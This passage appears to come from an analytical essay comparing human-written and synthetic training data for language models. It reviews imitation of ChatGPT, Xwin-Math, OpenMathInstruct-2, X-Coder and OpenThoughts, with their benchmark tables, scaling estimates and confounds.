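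The conference version also gives scores for summarizing news articles, measured by single-word overlap with a reference summary. "Targeted" data are ChatGPT outputs that the researchers generated for the task in question.

| Student | Imitation data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | general-purpose | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
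| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | general-purpose | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | none | 31 | 39.9 |

Summarization is an exception to the paper's main claim. General-purpose data raised the smaller student's score by 6.6 points, almost as much as targeted data did, though Gudibande and colleagues call the improvement slight. Summarizing an article takes little outside knowledge because the facts are in the prompt.

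The falls in Natural Questions scores may be partly due to answer format. The prompt asks for one or two words, and the answer has to match a reference exactly, but training on conversations with ChatGPT teaches a model to reply in paragraphs. The researchers attribute the declines to a conflict between conversational training data and the tests. Long replies can't explain the MMLU results, because the researchers scored that test by checking which answer letter the model gave the highest probability.

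Their training settings raise another doubt. Each update of the weights used 32 blocks of 2,048 tokens, or about 65,500 tokens. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rose from zero to its full value over the first 1,000 updates. A run on 20 million tokens has about 300 updates and so never reached a third of the full rate, while a run on 150 million tokens has about 2,300. The students with more data therefore also received larger updates. The full rate, 0.002, was 200 times the peak rate in the Chinese experiment, and updates that large can damage what a model learned in pretraining. If the paper gives the rate correctly, this damage may have offset some of the benefit of the extra data.

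Larger base models did help: with the same imitation data, scores on every test and ratings from human judges rose steadily from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models instead of looking for a shortcut in ChatGPT's outputs. But the comparison is uneven. GPT-2 is an older model with far less pretraining, so the first increase in size was also a change to a better kind of model. LLaMA 13B was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, over 6,000 times the largest imitation set, so although a better base model may well bring the bigger improvement, it is also far more expensive.

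### Style without ability

The same students did well with human judges. Gudibande and colleagues showed 71 crowd workers pairs of anonymous responses to 255 prompts, one from ChatGPT and one from a student, and took the majority opinion of three workers on each pair. The judges rated about 70% of the best student's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean the judges preferred the student, but it is still high for a model that had closed none of the gap on factual questions. The ratings leveled off early as the training data grew.

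The researchers compared the students' responses with ChatGPT's to see what the students had learned. They also sampled a second ChatGPT response to each prompt and compared it with the first, which gives a rough upper limit on how closely a student could match ChatGPT.

| Similarity to a ChatGPT response | LLaMA 13B | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
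| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap of single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation of lengths | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

More synthetic data did help the student model learn ChatGPT's manner of responding. By 150 million tokens, the student used lists almost exactly as ChatGPT did. It also picked up ChatGPT's caution, and its replies to provocative prompts became less toxic as the researchers added data.

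The training objective goes some way toward explaining why style comes first. Take an invented response of 200 tokens, three of which carry the key fact. If the student learns ChatGPT's manner well enough to double the probability of the other 197 tokens, the sum of −log p over the response falls by

197 × log 2 ≈ 137.

If it learns the fact, and the probability of those three tokens rises from 1% to 50%, the sum falls by only

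3 × log 50 ≈ 12.

All the examples also share a style. Tens of thousands of responses train the student to open with an overview and continue with a list, but a given fact may appear in only one of them.

Training a student model on facts it hasn't already learned can even do harm. Because the student lacks the knowledge behind ChatGPT's answers, it learns from such examples to make specific claims in a confident tone. Gudibande and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a way of getting a model to use knowledge it already has, and suggest that developers may therefore want to avoid imitating a teacher with more knowledge than the student.

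One of their examples is a question about two methods of reinforcement learning, REINFORCE and actor-critic. ChatGPT and the student both answer with an introduction, a list of differences and a closing paragraph. The student says that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but REINFORCE has no critic, which is the main difference between the methods. The researchers call the student's answer completely inaccurate. That is slightly harsh, because its opening sentence is roughly right, but nothing in its list of differences is true.

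Someone who doesn't know the subject, or who is paid by the task, could easily miss these errors, because fluency and a confident tone are obvious immediately, while checking a claim takes time. The choice of prompts made the errors even harder to notice. The researchers left out coding questions because crowd workers could not review them reliably, but a program that doesn't run is one of the clearest signs that a model lacks ability.

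GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern, with a somewhat stronger preference for ChatGPT, even though GPT-4 should have been harder to fool. The researchers took this as a sign that models may share some human biases. They took their judging procedure from Vicuna's makers, so the finding also casts doubt on the claim that Vicuna had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

The experiment does not measure these biases directly, which would require showing judges the same content in two styles, or correct and incorrect answers in the same style. The ratings may also reflect a real improvement, since the students stayed on task and plain LLaMA often does not. Most of the benchmarks could not detect this improvement because their prompts included worked examples, which were enough to keep even plain LLaMA on task.

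Judges can thus bias a comparison of human and synthetic data in favor of synthetic data, the opposite of the bias that exams like the Chinese one can introduce. A judge who likes lists and a confident tone will tend to prefer a model trained on ChatGPT's responses to one trained on Dolly's brief answers, even if the Dolly model makes fewer mistakes.

### Targeted data and reasoning traces

Models trained on the targeted data scored much higher on Natural Questions than those trained on the general-purpose data. The researchers took ten question-and-answer pairs from the test's validation set and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar pairs. Training on these raised LLaMA 13B's score from 20 to 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT's 31. The 7-billion-parameter model closed about a third of the gap.

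Few of the 6,000 pairs can have contained answers to the test questions, so most of the gain probably came from learning to give short answers to short questions, using facts that LLaMA had already learned. That fits the researchers' own view of fine-tuning, but it makes the result a less impressive example of transferring ability from ChatGPT. It also suggests that the synthetic data in the Chinese experiment might have done better if GPT-4 had written exam questions, because the data would then have resembled the test, as DoIT did.

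For summarization, the researchers had ChatGPT summarize about 200,000 real passages from an online collection. They tested the student models on news articles from elsewhere, so the larger student's 6.3-point gain is due less to similarity between the training and test data.

In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation could close the gap only with an "unwieldy amount" of data. In the 2024 abstract, they write that imitation teaches models to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs, but they conclude more firmly than before that adding more imitation data is not enough. In both versions, they caution that ChatGPT might have seen the tests in training, which would exaggerate the gap, and that better ways of collecting data might give better results.

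Better ways of collecting synthetic data soon improved the results. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them long solutions in which its model R1 had worked through a problem step by step. DeepSeek kept only solutions that reached the correct answer. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, R1 scored 79.8%. The fine-tuned models scored 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. DeepSeek trained them by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs, the same method that had left LLaMA's GSM8K score flat. The open project OpenThoughts was still getting better models from such data at 1.2 million examples.

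The Berkeley team was therefore wrong to expect so little from imitation in problem solving, but other parts of its argument hold up well. DeepSeek's data targeted mathematics, code and similar problems, much as the Berkeley team's successful data targeted single tasks. Scores still depended heavily on the base model, more than doubling from the smallest student to the largest. DeepSeek's students also started from Qwen models, which were pretrained on much more mathematics than LLaMA was.

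Long reasoning traces probably work because style and ability are harder to separate in mathematics. A typical ChatGPT answer from 2023 gave a conclusion with a short explanation, and a student model could copy that form without being able to reach the conclusion. A long trace breaks the problem into steps the student can manage, and includes checks and second attempts. A student that learns to work this way will get more answers right. This helps little with a question like "who owns the rights to baby shark song", one of the ten seeds in the Natural Questions experiment, because a model that never learned the answer cannot work it out.

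## Xwin-Math: from 7,500 human problems to 960,000 synthetic ones

In *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) got large gains in mathematics from short, ordinary solutions, ten months before DeepSeek released its reasoning traces. They trained a series of models called Xwin-Math, using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the teacher. Their main student was LLaMA-2 7B, a general-purpose model from Meta. Without fine-tuning, it solves only 14.6% of the problems in GSM8K and 2.5% of those in MATH, two standard tests, according to *MetaMath* (2023), a paper on an earlier synthetic dataset.

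GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. MATH contains high-school competition problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. People wrote the problems in both datasets. Li and colleagues used the training problems both as the human data in their comparison and as the seeds for the synthetic data.

### Writing a new problem

The procedure has three steps. First, GPT-4 Turbo receives one training problem and writes a similar but new one, which has to agree with common sense, make sense without the original and not reveal its own solution. Second, still responding to the same prompt, the model tries to solve the new problem and revises it if something is wrong. Third, in response to a separate prompt, it writes a step-by-step solution to the final version.

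One original problem is about Randy, who has 60 mango trees and "5 less than half as many coconut trees". GPT-4 Turbo turned this into Maria, who has 80 apple trees and 4 less than a third as many cherry trees. While trying to solve the new problem, it changed the 80 apple trees to 81 because a third of 80 is not a whole number.

The procedure checks only the question, not the solution. GPT-4 Turbo scored 94.8% on GSM8K and 64.5% on MATH, so if its new competition problems were as hard as those in MATH, about a third of their solutions were wrong. Leaving out the question check lowered a 70-billion-parameter student model's MATH score by only about one point and made no significant difference on GSM8K.

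### Equal numbers

Li and colleagues first trained LLaMA-2 7B on equal numbers of human and synthetic problems, up to the total number of human problems available.

| Training problems | GSM8K, human | GSM8K, synthetic | MATH, human | MATH, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 940 | 26.7 | 25.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 1,880 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 3,750 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 7,500 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 |

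Models trained on the human problems score higher in all eight comparisons, but never by more than 1.1 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of almost 3 points, and none of the GSM8K gaps means much alone. A lead in all eight comparisons is harder to explain by chance, even though they share test problems and so aren't independent. The synthetic problems are probably slightly worse as training data.

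### Who wrote the solutions

The student models in the "human" columns may have been trained on the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K and MATH, or on solutions GPT-4 Turbo wrote for the same problems. Li and colleagues don't say which.

The second is much more likely. They describe the comparison as one between real and synthetic questions. When they compared their method with MetaMath's, they also had GPT-4 Turbo write the responses to MetaMath's published questions, so that both fine-tuned models learned from responses by the same model.

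The scores also suggest that the human problems in the Xwin-Math experiment did not come with human solutions. If they had, the synthetic set should have won easily, but it lost by 0.7 points. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), a Mistral model trained on the human solutions to GSM8K scored 44.2%, and the same model trained on GPT-4's solutions scored 62.0%. On algebra problems from MATH, the scores were 19.4% and 32.4%. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) suggests that solutions from other models are more predictable to a model than human ones (they have lower perplexity), and that models may learn better from familiar text.

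So the comparison is almost certainly between human and synthetic problems, with synthetic solutions to both. It is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo could write problems nearly as useful as human-written ones, but it doesn't show how useful human-written solutions would be.

### The substitution rate

These scores are enough to estimate how many synthetic problems it takes to match one human problem. Let g be the gap at 7,500 examples and d the gain from the last doubling of the synthetic data. The student needs g/d of a further doubling to catch up, so

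k = 2^(g/d),

which is the earlier formula exp(g/b) with the slope measured per doubling. For the two tests,

GSM8K: k = 2^(0.7/7.3) ≈ 1.07

MATH: k = 2^(0.5/1.9) ≈ 1.20.

Closing the gap on GSM8K would take roughly 8,000 synthetic problems instead of 7,500, an increase of about 7%. On MATH it would take roughly 9,000, or about 20% more. The increase is larger for MATH, even though the gap is smaller, because accuracy there rises more slowly as problems are added at this point.

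The GSM8K figure is fairly stable, since the same calculation at 3,750 examples gives 1.08. For MATH it gives 1.46, so the 20% is a rough estimate. Test noise adds uncertainty too. If the true gap on GSM8K were 3 points, the rate would rise to 1.33. But all of these rates are far below the price ratio in Unnatural Instructions, where one human-written example cost as much as 25 generated ones. At a rate of 1.2, a synthetic problem only has to be 17% cheaper than a human one to be better value.

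The rate applies only to sets of up to 7,500 problems, because Li and colleagues had no more human ones to test.

### A hundred times as many

They then let the synthetic sets grow to 960,000 problems for GSM8K and 480,000 for MATH, with a separate student for each.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, 7,500 human problems | 50.2 | 8.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, full synthetic set | 82.6 | 40.6 |
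| LLaMA-2 13B, full synthetic set | 88.1 | 44.9 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, full synthetic set | 90.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the teacher | 94.8 | 64.5 |

Fine-tuning on the synthetic set gave scores 32 points higher on both tests than fine-tuning on its seed data, and Li and colleagues saw no clear plateau. On GSM8K, the seven doublings from 7,500 to 960,000 problems added an average of 4.7 points each, down from 7.3 points for the doubling before them. Some slowing is inevitable as a score approaches 100%.

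On MATH the curve got steeper. Six doublings added about 5.5 points each, after a doubling that had added only 1.9. A straight line through the last two points of the small experiment would have predicted about 19% at 480,000 problems, less than half the actual score. Anyone who had judged synthetic data by the first 7,500 examples would have given up too early. (A log curve is a poor description of a test on which the student starts near zero, because it has to master several skills before it gets a whole problem right.)

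The method of generating problems mattered only with larger datasets. With 7,500 or 30,000 examples, simple edits such as changing the numbers in a problem worked about as well as writing a new one. With more data, new problems and problems with an added constraint worked better.

The easiest of the three claims about closing the gap is that models trained on synthetic problems outperform those trained on the human seed problems. It was easier than usual to achieve here because each synthetic problem improved the students almost as much as a human one. The students also trained longer on the larger set, since they made three passes through their data regardless of its size. GPT-4 Turbo was far better at mathematics than any of the students before training and was still ahead of them all afterward.

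In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much the teacher matters. They collected solutions to MATH problems from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter base model that was also the student. They kept only solutions with the correct answer and used the same number from each model for every problem. The student scored 37.9% after training on the large model's solutions and 30.1% after training on its own. A student can improve without a stronger teacher, but this one scored almost 8 points higher with one.

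The teacher's mistakes seem to do less harm than one would expect. Toshniwal and colleagues deliberately mixed in solutions with wrong answers, and with at least 256,000 examples, the student's score barely fell when 20% of them were wrong. The share of wrong solutions may have been higher than that for Xwin-Math's competition problems, but the rising scores suggest that the errors did no serious harm there either.

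### More reliable or more able

Li and colleagues argue that the extra data did not teach the student model to solve new kinds of problem. They had the model answer each test problem 256 times, with some randomness, and computed two scores. Pass@256 is the share of problems it solved at least once. The other score is the average share of the 256 answers that were correct, which is close to the usual score for a single try.

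After fine-tuning on only 7,500 synthetic examples, LLaMA-2 7B had a Pass@256 of 97.7% on GSM8K and 72.0% on a sample of 500 problems from MATH. Its average shares of correct answers were 48.2% and 7.9%. The model could produce a correct answer to most problems, but it usually didn't. As the researchers added data, the average share of correct answers rose steeply, while Pass@256 changed only slightly, a result they state for the 70-billion-parameter model. They conclude that more data made the model more reliable but not more capable.

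One test problem asks for the total of 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The model fine-tuned on 7,500 examples correctly calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, but added the three numbers incorrectly and got 605. When its words were chosen with some randomness, the same model got the correct total, 595. The model fine-tuned on 960,000 examples got 595 on the first try.

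Small improvements in each step compound over a solution. If a problem takes s steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it solves the problem with probability pˢ. Li and colleagues fitted this formula to the GSM8K results and estimated p at 78.9% with 7,500 examples, 89.7% with 120,000 and 94.2% with 960,000. For a five-step problem, the chance of success rises from 31% to 58% to 74%. The formula overestimated accuracy on the longest problems, which were rare in the training data. When the researchers resampled the data to include more long solutions, the model did better on long problems and no worse on short ones. As the data grew, calculation errors declined faster than reasoning errors.

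Pass@256 is a generous measure of ability, however. A student that gets a problem right once in a hundred tries has a

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%

chance of being credited with it. Some of those successes will be luck, because only the final answer counts and in GSM8K that is nearly always a whole number. Toshniwal and colleagues found that this happens a lot with small models. They collected solutions from the 8-billion-parameter base model that all ended in the correct answer, and their automatic filters rejected between 45% and 67% of them as poor. The filters also reject some good solutions, but even half that rate would mean that a good deal of the "ability" in Pass@256 is not sound reasoning.

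Pass@256 also had little room to rise on GSM8K, where it started at 97.7%. The researchers measured it after a first round of fine-tuning, which they justified by assuming that fine-tuning does not add ability, part of what they set out to show. The MATH result is more informative, because 28% of the problems remained unsolved after 256 tries and more data did little to reduce that share.

A user who asks once and can't recognize the correct answer among 256 gets no benefit from a high Pass@256, so the distinction matters less for using the model than for predicting where the gains will stop. If fine-tuning mostly makes existing ability reliable, the single-try score should level off somewhere below the original Pass@256. The 7-billion-parameter student, at 82.6% and 40.6%, still had room to improve on both tests.

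### Tests that resemble the seeds

Both tests come from the same collections as the seed problems, so the synthetic problems resemble the test problems in topic, length and form. Li and colleagues therefore also tried their 70-billion-parameter models on the 2023 Hungarian high-school mathematics final and had people grade the answers.

| Model | Hungarian exam |
|---|---|
| Xwin-Math, 480,000 problems from GSM8K seeds | 22% |
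| Xwin-Math, 120,000 from MATH seeds | 51% |
| Xwin-Math, 480,000 from MATH seeds | 59% |
| Xwin-Math, 480,000, half from each | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 68% |

More data helped here too, and the model trained on the mixed set came close to GPT-4. The exam has only 33 problems, so the difference between 59% and 65% is about two problems, but the 22% score is far too low to be noise. A model can train on nearly half a million grade-school problems and still fail a high-school exam, so volume does not make up for seeds that are too easy. The researchers did not test a model trained only on the human problems, so it is unclear how much of the 32-point advantage over the seeds would carry over to this exam.

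Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, approached the same question by having people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on these than on the original. The Xwin models also tended to score lower, though less consistently than the worst-affected model families. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that developers train on data similar to the test, as Xwin-Math does. A drop of this size is far too small to explain a rise from 50% to 83%.

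A more direct danger is that the teacher reproduces test problems. Toshniwal and colleagues used a language model to look for paraphrases of test problems among 569,000 new problems generated from the MATH training set, and removed about 50,000. A search for shared strings of words would have missed one in which Alice and Bob sit opposite each other at a round table, where the test problem has Fred and Gwen.

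Li and colleagues checked for leakage differently, by comparing the student's average loss on solutions to test problems with its loss on solutions to new problems modeled on them. If test problems had leaked into the training data, the loss should be lower on the test problems. The two losses were almost the same (0.52 and 0.50 on GSM8K, 0.59 and 0.58 on MATH). That rules out large-scale leakage, but training on paraphrases of a small share of the test problems would barely change the average.

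### Larger sets and harder tests

Later in 2024, *Skywork-Math* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained the same student, LLaMA-2 7B, on 2.5 million examples, again with GPT-4 as the teacher. Its seed problems came from MATH and several other collections, but not GSM8K. With about five times as much data as Xwin-Math, the student scored 47.7% on MATH, 7 points higher. That is a gain of 3 points per doubling of the data, down from 5.5, but the two teams graded answers differently, and Zeng and colleagues warn that grading rules can change a MATH score by up to 5 points.

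Their student model scored 72.9% on GSM8K, almost 10 points below Xwin-Math's, despite training on more than twice as many examples. Xwin-Math's seed problems came from the same collection as the test, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

Zeng and colleagues also found that the gains began to flatten as they approached 2.1 million examples. When they added 400,000 problems generated from the harder MATH seeds, scores rose again. LLaMA-2 improved mainly at the middle levels of difficulty, but its score on the hardest level fell from 19.6% to 18.7%.

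OpenMathInstruct-2 is larger still, with 14 million examples. Toshniwal and colleagues at NVIDIA used Llama 3.1 405B to write 592,000 new problems from the MATH and GSM8K training sets. They had it solve each one 32 times and kept the solutions that agreed with the most common answer. Requiring at least 24 of the 32 to agree lowered a student model's score from 50.1% to 42.0%, but this stricter rule also cut the data by more than half and probably removed the hardest problems first.

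OpenMathInstruct-2 trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1, 2, 5 and 14 million examples. The model's MATH score rose with each increase and showed no sign of a plateau. It reached 67.8%, compared with 51.9% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. These results don't directly continue Xwin-Math's curve, because the base model is better and most of the added examples were further solutions to the same problems, which may help less than new problems.

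Both benchmarks are now saturated. Zhang and colleagues noted that the top models had passed 95% on GSM8K by June 2024. Qwen2.5-Math, an open model with 7 billion parameters, reached 83.6% on MATH that year, and the best models have since come close to full marks. Developers can no longer use either test to find out whether more synthetic data would improve a strong model.

*AgentMath* (late 2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on synthetic solutions that included code the model could run as it worked. Its scores on AIME, a harder test than MATH, were still rising at the largest data size. Going from 2,000 to 300,000 examples raised its score on the 2024 competition from 27.2% to 78.4%, and on the 2025 competition from 21.1% to 72.2%. That is about 7 points per doubling on both, a steeper rise than Xwin-Math achieved on MATH. Before scaling up, the researchers had to repair the data, which had inconsistent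 formatting and code that would not run. The unrefined version brought the model to only 35.3% on the 2024 competition, compared with 60.5% after they refined the data and the training method.

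## X-Coder: synthetic programming tasks against real ones

Li and colleagues had only 7,500 human problems to use, and they did not check the solutions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Contest programming is better on both counts, because websites have published tens of thousands of problems and anyone can test a program by running it. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training models on up to 200,000 synthetic programming tasks with training them on about 28,000 real ones.

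Models wrote the responses in both sets, so this compares human-written and synthetic instructions, as Xwin-Math did. The main student was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model that Alibaba had already tuned for programming. The main test was LiveCodeBench v5, a set of 268 recent contest problems. The student solved 17.5% of them before the new training.

### From old code to new tasks

To make the synthetic tasks, Wu and colleagues took 10,000 problems and their solutions from TACO, a public collection of contest problems, and had GPT-4o list the features of each, such as the algorithm, the data structures and the type of problem. GPT-4o then expanded the resulting list of about 84,000 features to about 583,000 by adding related ones (bubble sort alongside quicksort, for example) and more advanced versions. The same extraction from 28,000 real tasks, without the additions, gave 429,000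 features.

OpenAI's o3-mini turned these features into tasks in two steps. It first picked features from a sample that could fit together in one problem and described how they would do so. It then wrote the problem in the style of one of three contest websites. When a model did all this in one step, it tended to use fewer features and write easy problems. A student model trained on 32,000 one-step tasks scored 34.8%, compared with 40.1% for two-step tasks.

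### Tests without an answer key

A newly invented task has no correct answer to check against. Wu and colleagues had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 write a set of test inputs for each task. R1-0528 and another reasoning model, Qwen3-235B, then wrote about eight candidate programs per task. The researchers ran every candidate on every input and took the most common output for each input as the expected one. If six programs print 14 and two print 15, the expected output is 14.

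They then split the tests in half. On one half, each candidate program A gets the score

S(A) = Σ wᵢ · [A(xᵢ) = ŷᵢ],

where xᵢ is a test input, ŷᵢ is the majority's output, and the bracket is 1 if the program's output matches it and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ runs from 1 for the quarter of tests with the smallest input files to 4 for the quarter with the largest, since large inputs tend to be harder. The program with the highest score becomes the response, provided it also does best, or nearly so, on the other half of the tests. Finally, the researchers had GPT-5 attempt the tasks and discarded the 36.9% on which it failed every test, on the assumption that those tasks were probably faulty.

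A program's score here depends on agreeing with the majority. If most candidates make the same mistake, their wrong output becomes the expected one, and a correct program scores lower than a wrong one. This is most likely on the hardest tasks. On 500 real problems with known answers, a vote among eight programs gave the right output 94.7% of the time. Drawing four candidates from two families of models instead of one improved the vote's accuracy by 2.6 points, presumably because different models make different mistakes.

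Wu and colleagues also checked 150 of the finished examples by hand. They judged 90.0% of the tasks well defined and 87.3% of the chosen solutions correct. That is a far lower error rate than in Unnatural Instructions. The expected outputs were also right for 87.3% of the tasks. Nearly all the errors came from one type of task, for which the pipeline produced empty outputs, and the researchers added a filter to remove these.

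The 87.3% figure for solutions may be a little high. A classifier rated 90% of a sample of the tasks at 2,400 to 2,600 on the scale of the contest site Codeforces, which is grandmaster level, and a person reading a solution to such a hard task can easily miss a bug. But the same procedure chose a program that passed every official test for 85.0% of the 500 real problems, so the figure is believable.

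### The comparison with real tasks

The real tasks came from *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025), which merged several public collections and removed duplicates, leaving 28,904 problems from ten websites. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 736,712 Python solutions to them, about 25 per problem. The models fine-tuned on these solutions kept improving, with no plateau, as the training set grew from 25,000 solutions to the full number. Adding new, varied and difficult problems brought the biggest gains, but Ahmad and colleagues had run out of them and suggested that researchers might have to find or construct more.

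Wu and colleagues trained the same student on each set.

| Training data | Average score | Solved at least once in 8 tries | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 real tasks, about 26 solutions each | 53.6 | 69.0 | 95.2 | 67.0 | 21.8 |
| 25,000 synthetic tasks, 8 solutions each | 52.5 | 74.9 | 82.0 | 67.4 | 27.7 |
| 200,000 synthetic tasks, 1 solution each | 60.3 | 77.0 | 96.8 | 73.3 | 37.8 |

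With similar numbers of tasks, the average scores differ by 1.1 points, which is less than the variation between attempts by the same model. Training on synthetic tasks gave better results on hard problems and much worse results on easy ones, as one would expect from tasks written at grandmaster level. With 200,000 synthetic tasks, the student was ahead at every difficulty level and by 6.7 points overall.

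In X-Coder, the larger number of synthetic tasks let them first match and then outperform real ones. A synthetic task seems to help about as much as a real one, but a model can write 200,000 of them, while Ahmad and colleagues could find only 28,904 real ones. Paying people to write another 170,000 contest problems would be extremely expensive, so developers can practically choose only between more synthetic tasks and no more tasks.

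### How the score grew

With one solution per task, the score rose at every step as Wu and colleagues went from 32,000 tasks to 64,000, 128,000 and 200,000. They describe the rise as going from 43.7% to 62.7%. But their main results give the same student 60.3%, plus or minus 2.5, after training on 200,000 tasks. (Neither figure includes the reinforcement learning that followed, which brought the score to 62.9%.)

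The 62.7% score probably comes from a single attempt at the test, and the 60.3% score from an average of eight. On a test of 268 problems, 62.7% and 43.7% correspond to 168 and 117 correct answers, as expected from single attempts. No whole number of correct answers gives 60.3%, so that figure has to be an average. The growth curve probably ends on a lucky run, and 60.3% is the better estimate of the model's score after training on 200,000 tasks.

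The bottom of the curve is less certain, because the researchers got 35.9% and 40.1% instead of 43.7% in other experiments with 32,000 of their two-step tasks. The training settings may have differed, but scores at this one size span 8 points, so the slope can only be estimated at 6 to 9 points per doubling. Even 6 points is steep, and similar to AgentMath's gain on competition mathematics.

The gain also depends on the student model. The same 200,000 examples raised Llama 3.1 8B from 11.8% to only 42.7%. Training raised Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, from 39.7% to 63.0% when it could use up to 32,000 tokens per answer. When it could use 80,000, it scored 63.1% before training and 63.2% after. The synthetic data apparently helped it finish in fewer tokens but didn't help it solve more problems. Reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks did raise its score, to 67.3%. A model that already reasons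 well may therefore gain little from imitating such solutions, however many there are.

### What else differed

Differences in the solutions may explain much of the synthetic tasks' 6.7-point lead over real ones. For the real tasks, Ahmad and colleagues used the original R1 and cut off its output at 16,000 tokens. For the synthetic tasks, Wu and colleagues used a later version of R1 along with Qwen3-235B. Their median solution is 17,431 tokens long, so more than half of their solutions are longer than any solution to the real tasks.

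Longer reasoning can raise scores considerably. When Wu and colleagues kept the 200,000 tasks but replaced the long solutions with short ones from a model that does not reason at length, the student scored 43.1% instead of 60.3%. The solutions in OpenCodeReasoning also contain long reasoning, so the effect there would be much smaller, but a fraction of that 17-point difference would be enough to account for the lead. The choice of teacher matters too. In a test with 32,000 tasks, the student's score fell from 35.9% to 27.7% when a smaller open model wrote the tasks, tests and solutions.

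Training time is another possible confound. Wu and colleagues made eight passes through their data, and their student scored 42.9% after three. Ahmad and colleagues made only three passes when they trained their own models, but three passes through 736,712 examples is still more training than eight passes through 200,000. To settle the matter, researchers could have the newer teachers solve the 28,904 real problems again and train a student on the results for just as long.

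X-Coder also depends on human work. Its 10,000 seeds came from TACO, one of the collections from which Ahmad and colleagues took their real tasks, and its teacher models had very likely been trained on many contest problems. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both points and claim only that none of the tasks, solutions or tests used in training came directly from people. The new tasks do not seem to be disguised copies of the test problems in LiveCodeBench. On a measure of shared wording, both the new and the real tasks overlapped little with those problems, and the new tasks overlapped less.

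### One teacher for every question

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) avoided most of these problems by having the same teacher answer questions from every source. They gathered 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. Some questions were written by people, some by a model with little or no seed material, and some by a model working from existing text. They took 31,600 questions from each source, repeating questions where a source had too few, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer all of them, even those that already had a human answer. They then trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set.

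| Subject | Source | Who wrote the questions | Student's score in the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OpenMathInstruct-2 | a model | 58.8 |
| Mathematics | NuminaMath | people | 58.5 |
| Programming | OpenCodeReasoning | people | 27.5 |
| Programming | "Code golf" puzzles from the website StackExchange | people | 25.3 |
| Science | Organic chemistry textbooks | a model, from the text | 45.3 |
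| Science | Physics questions from StackExchange | people | 43.2 |

These were among the best sources in each subject. Guha and colleagues found no clear pattern favouring human or synthetic questions. The mathematics scores have a standard error of about 1 point, so the top two are effectively tied. The choice of source mattered far more than whether its questions were human-written or synthetic. The student model trained on the programming source with the lowest overall score got 7.0% in programming, about 20 points below the best.

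Human-written questions gave better results in programming, but perhaps only because the synthetic sources available at the time were not good enough. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 64,000 tasks from an earlier pipeline for general programming gave a score of 25.4% on LiveCodeBench, while the same number from their own pipeline, designed for programming contests, gave 46.3%. Whether human-written or synthetic tasks do better can therefore depend on which pipeline produced the synthetic ones.

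Guha and colleagues chose the best option at each stage and scaled the result up to 1.2 million examples. Of these, 850,000 are mathematics examples with questions from OpenMathInstruct-2, so a model wrote most of the instructions and all the responses. The resulting student model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 8.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On a later set of LiveCodeBench problems, the score rose from 16.3% to 51.7%.

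Volume explains only part of the improvement. In smaller experiments, scores generally rose between 316 and 31,600 examples, but they also rose at a fixed size as the researchers improved the questions and changed the teacher. The student trained on their previous dataset, which already had about a million examples, scored 38.7% on AIME 2025. The later 15-point improvement can hardly have come from another 200,000 examples. An important change was replacing R1 with QwQ-32B as the teacher, which raised the student's mathematics score from 64.8% to 71.6% in a test with 31,600 examples. QwQ-32B was the better teacher even though it scores lower than R1 on several of the benchmarks.

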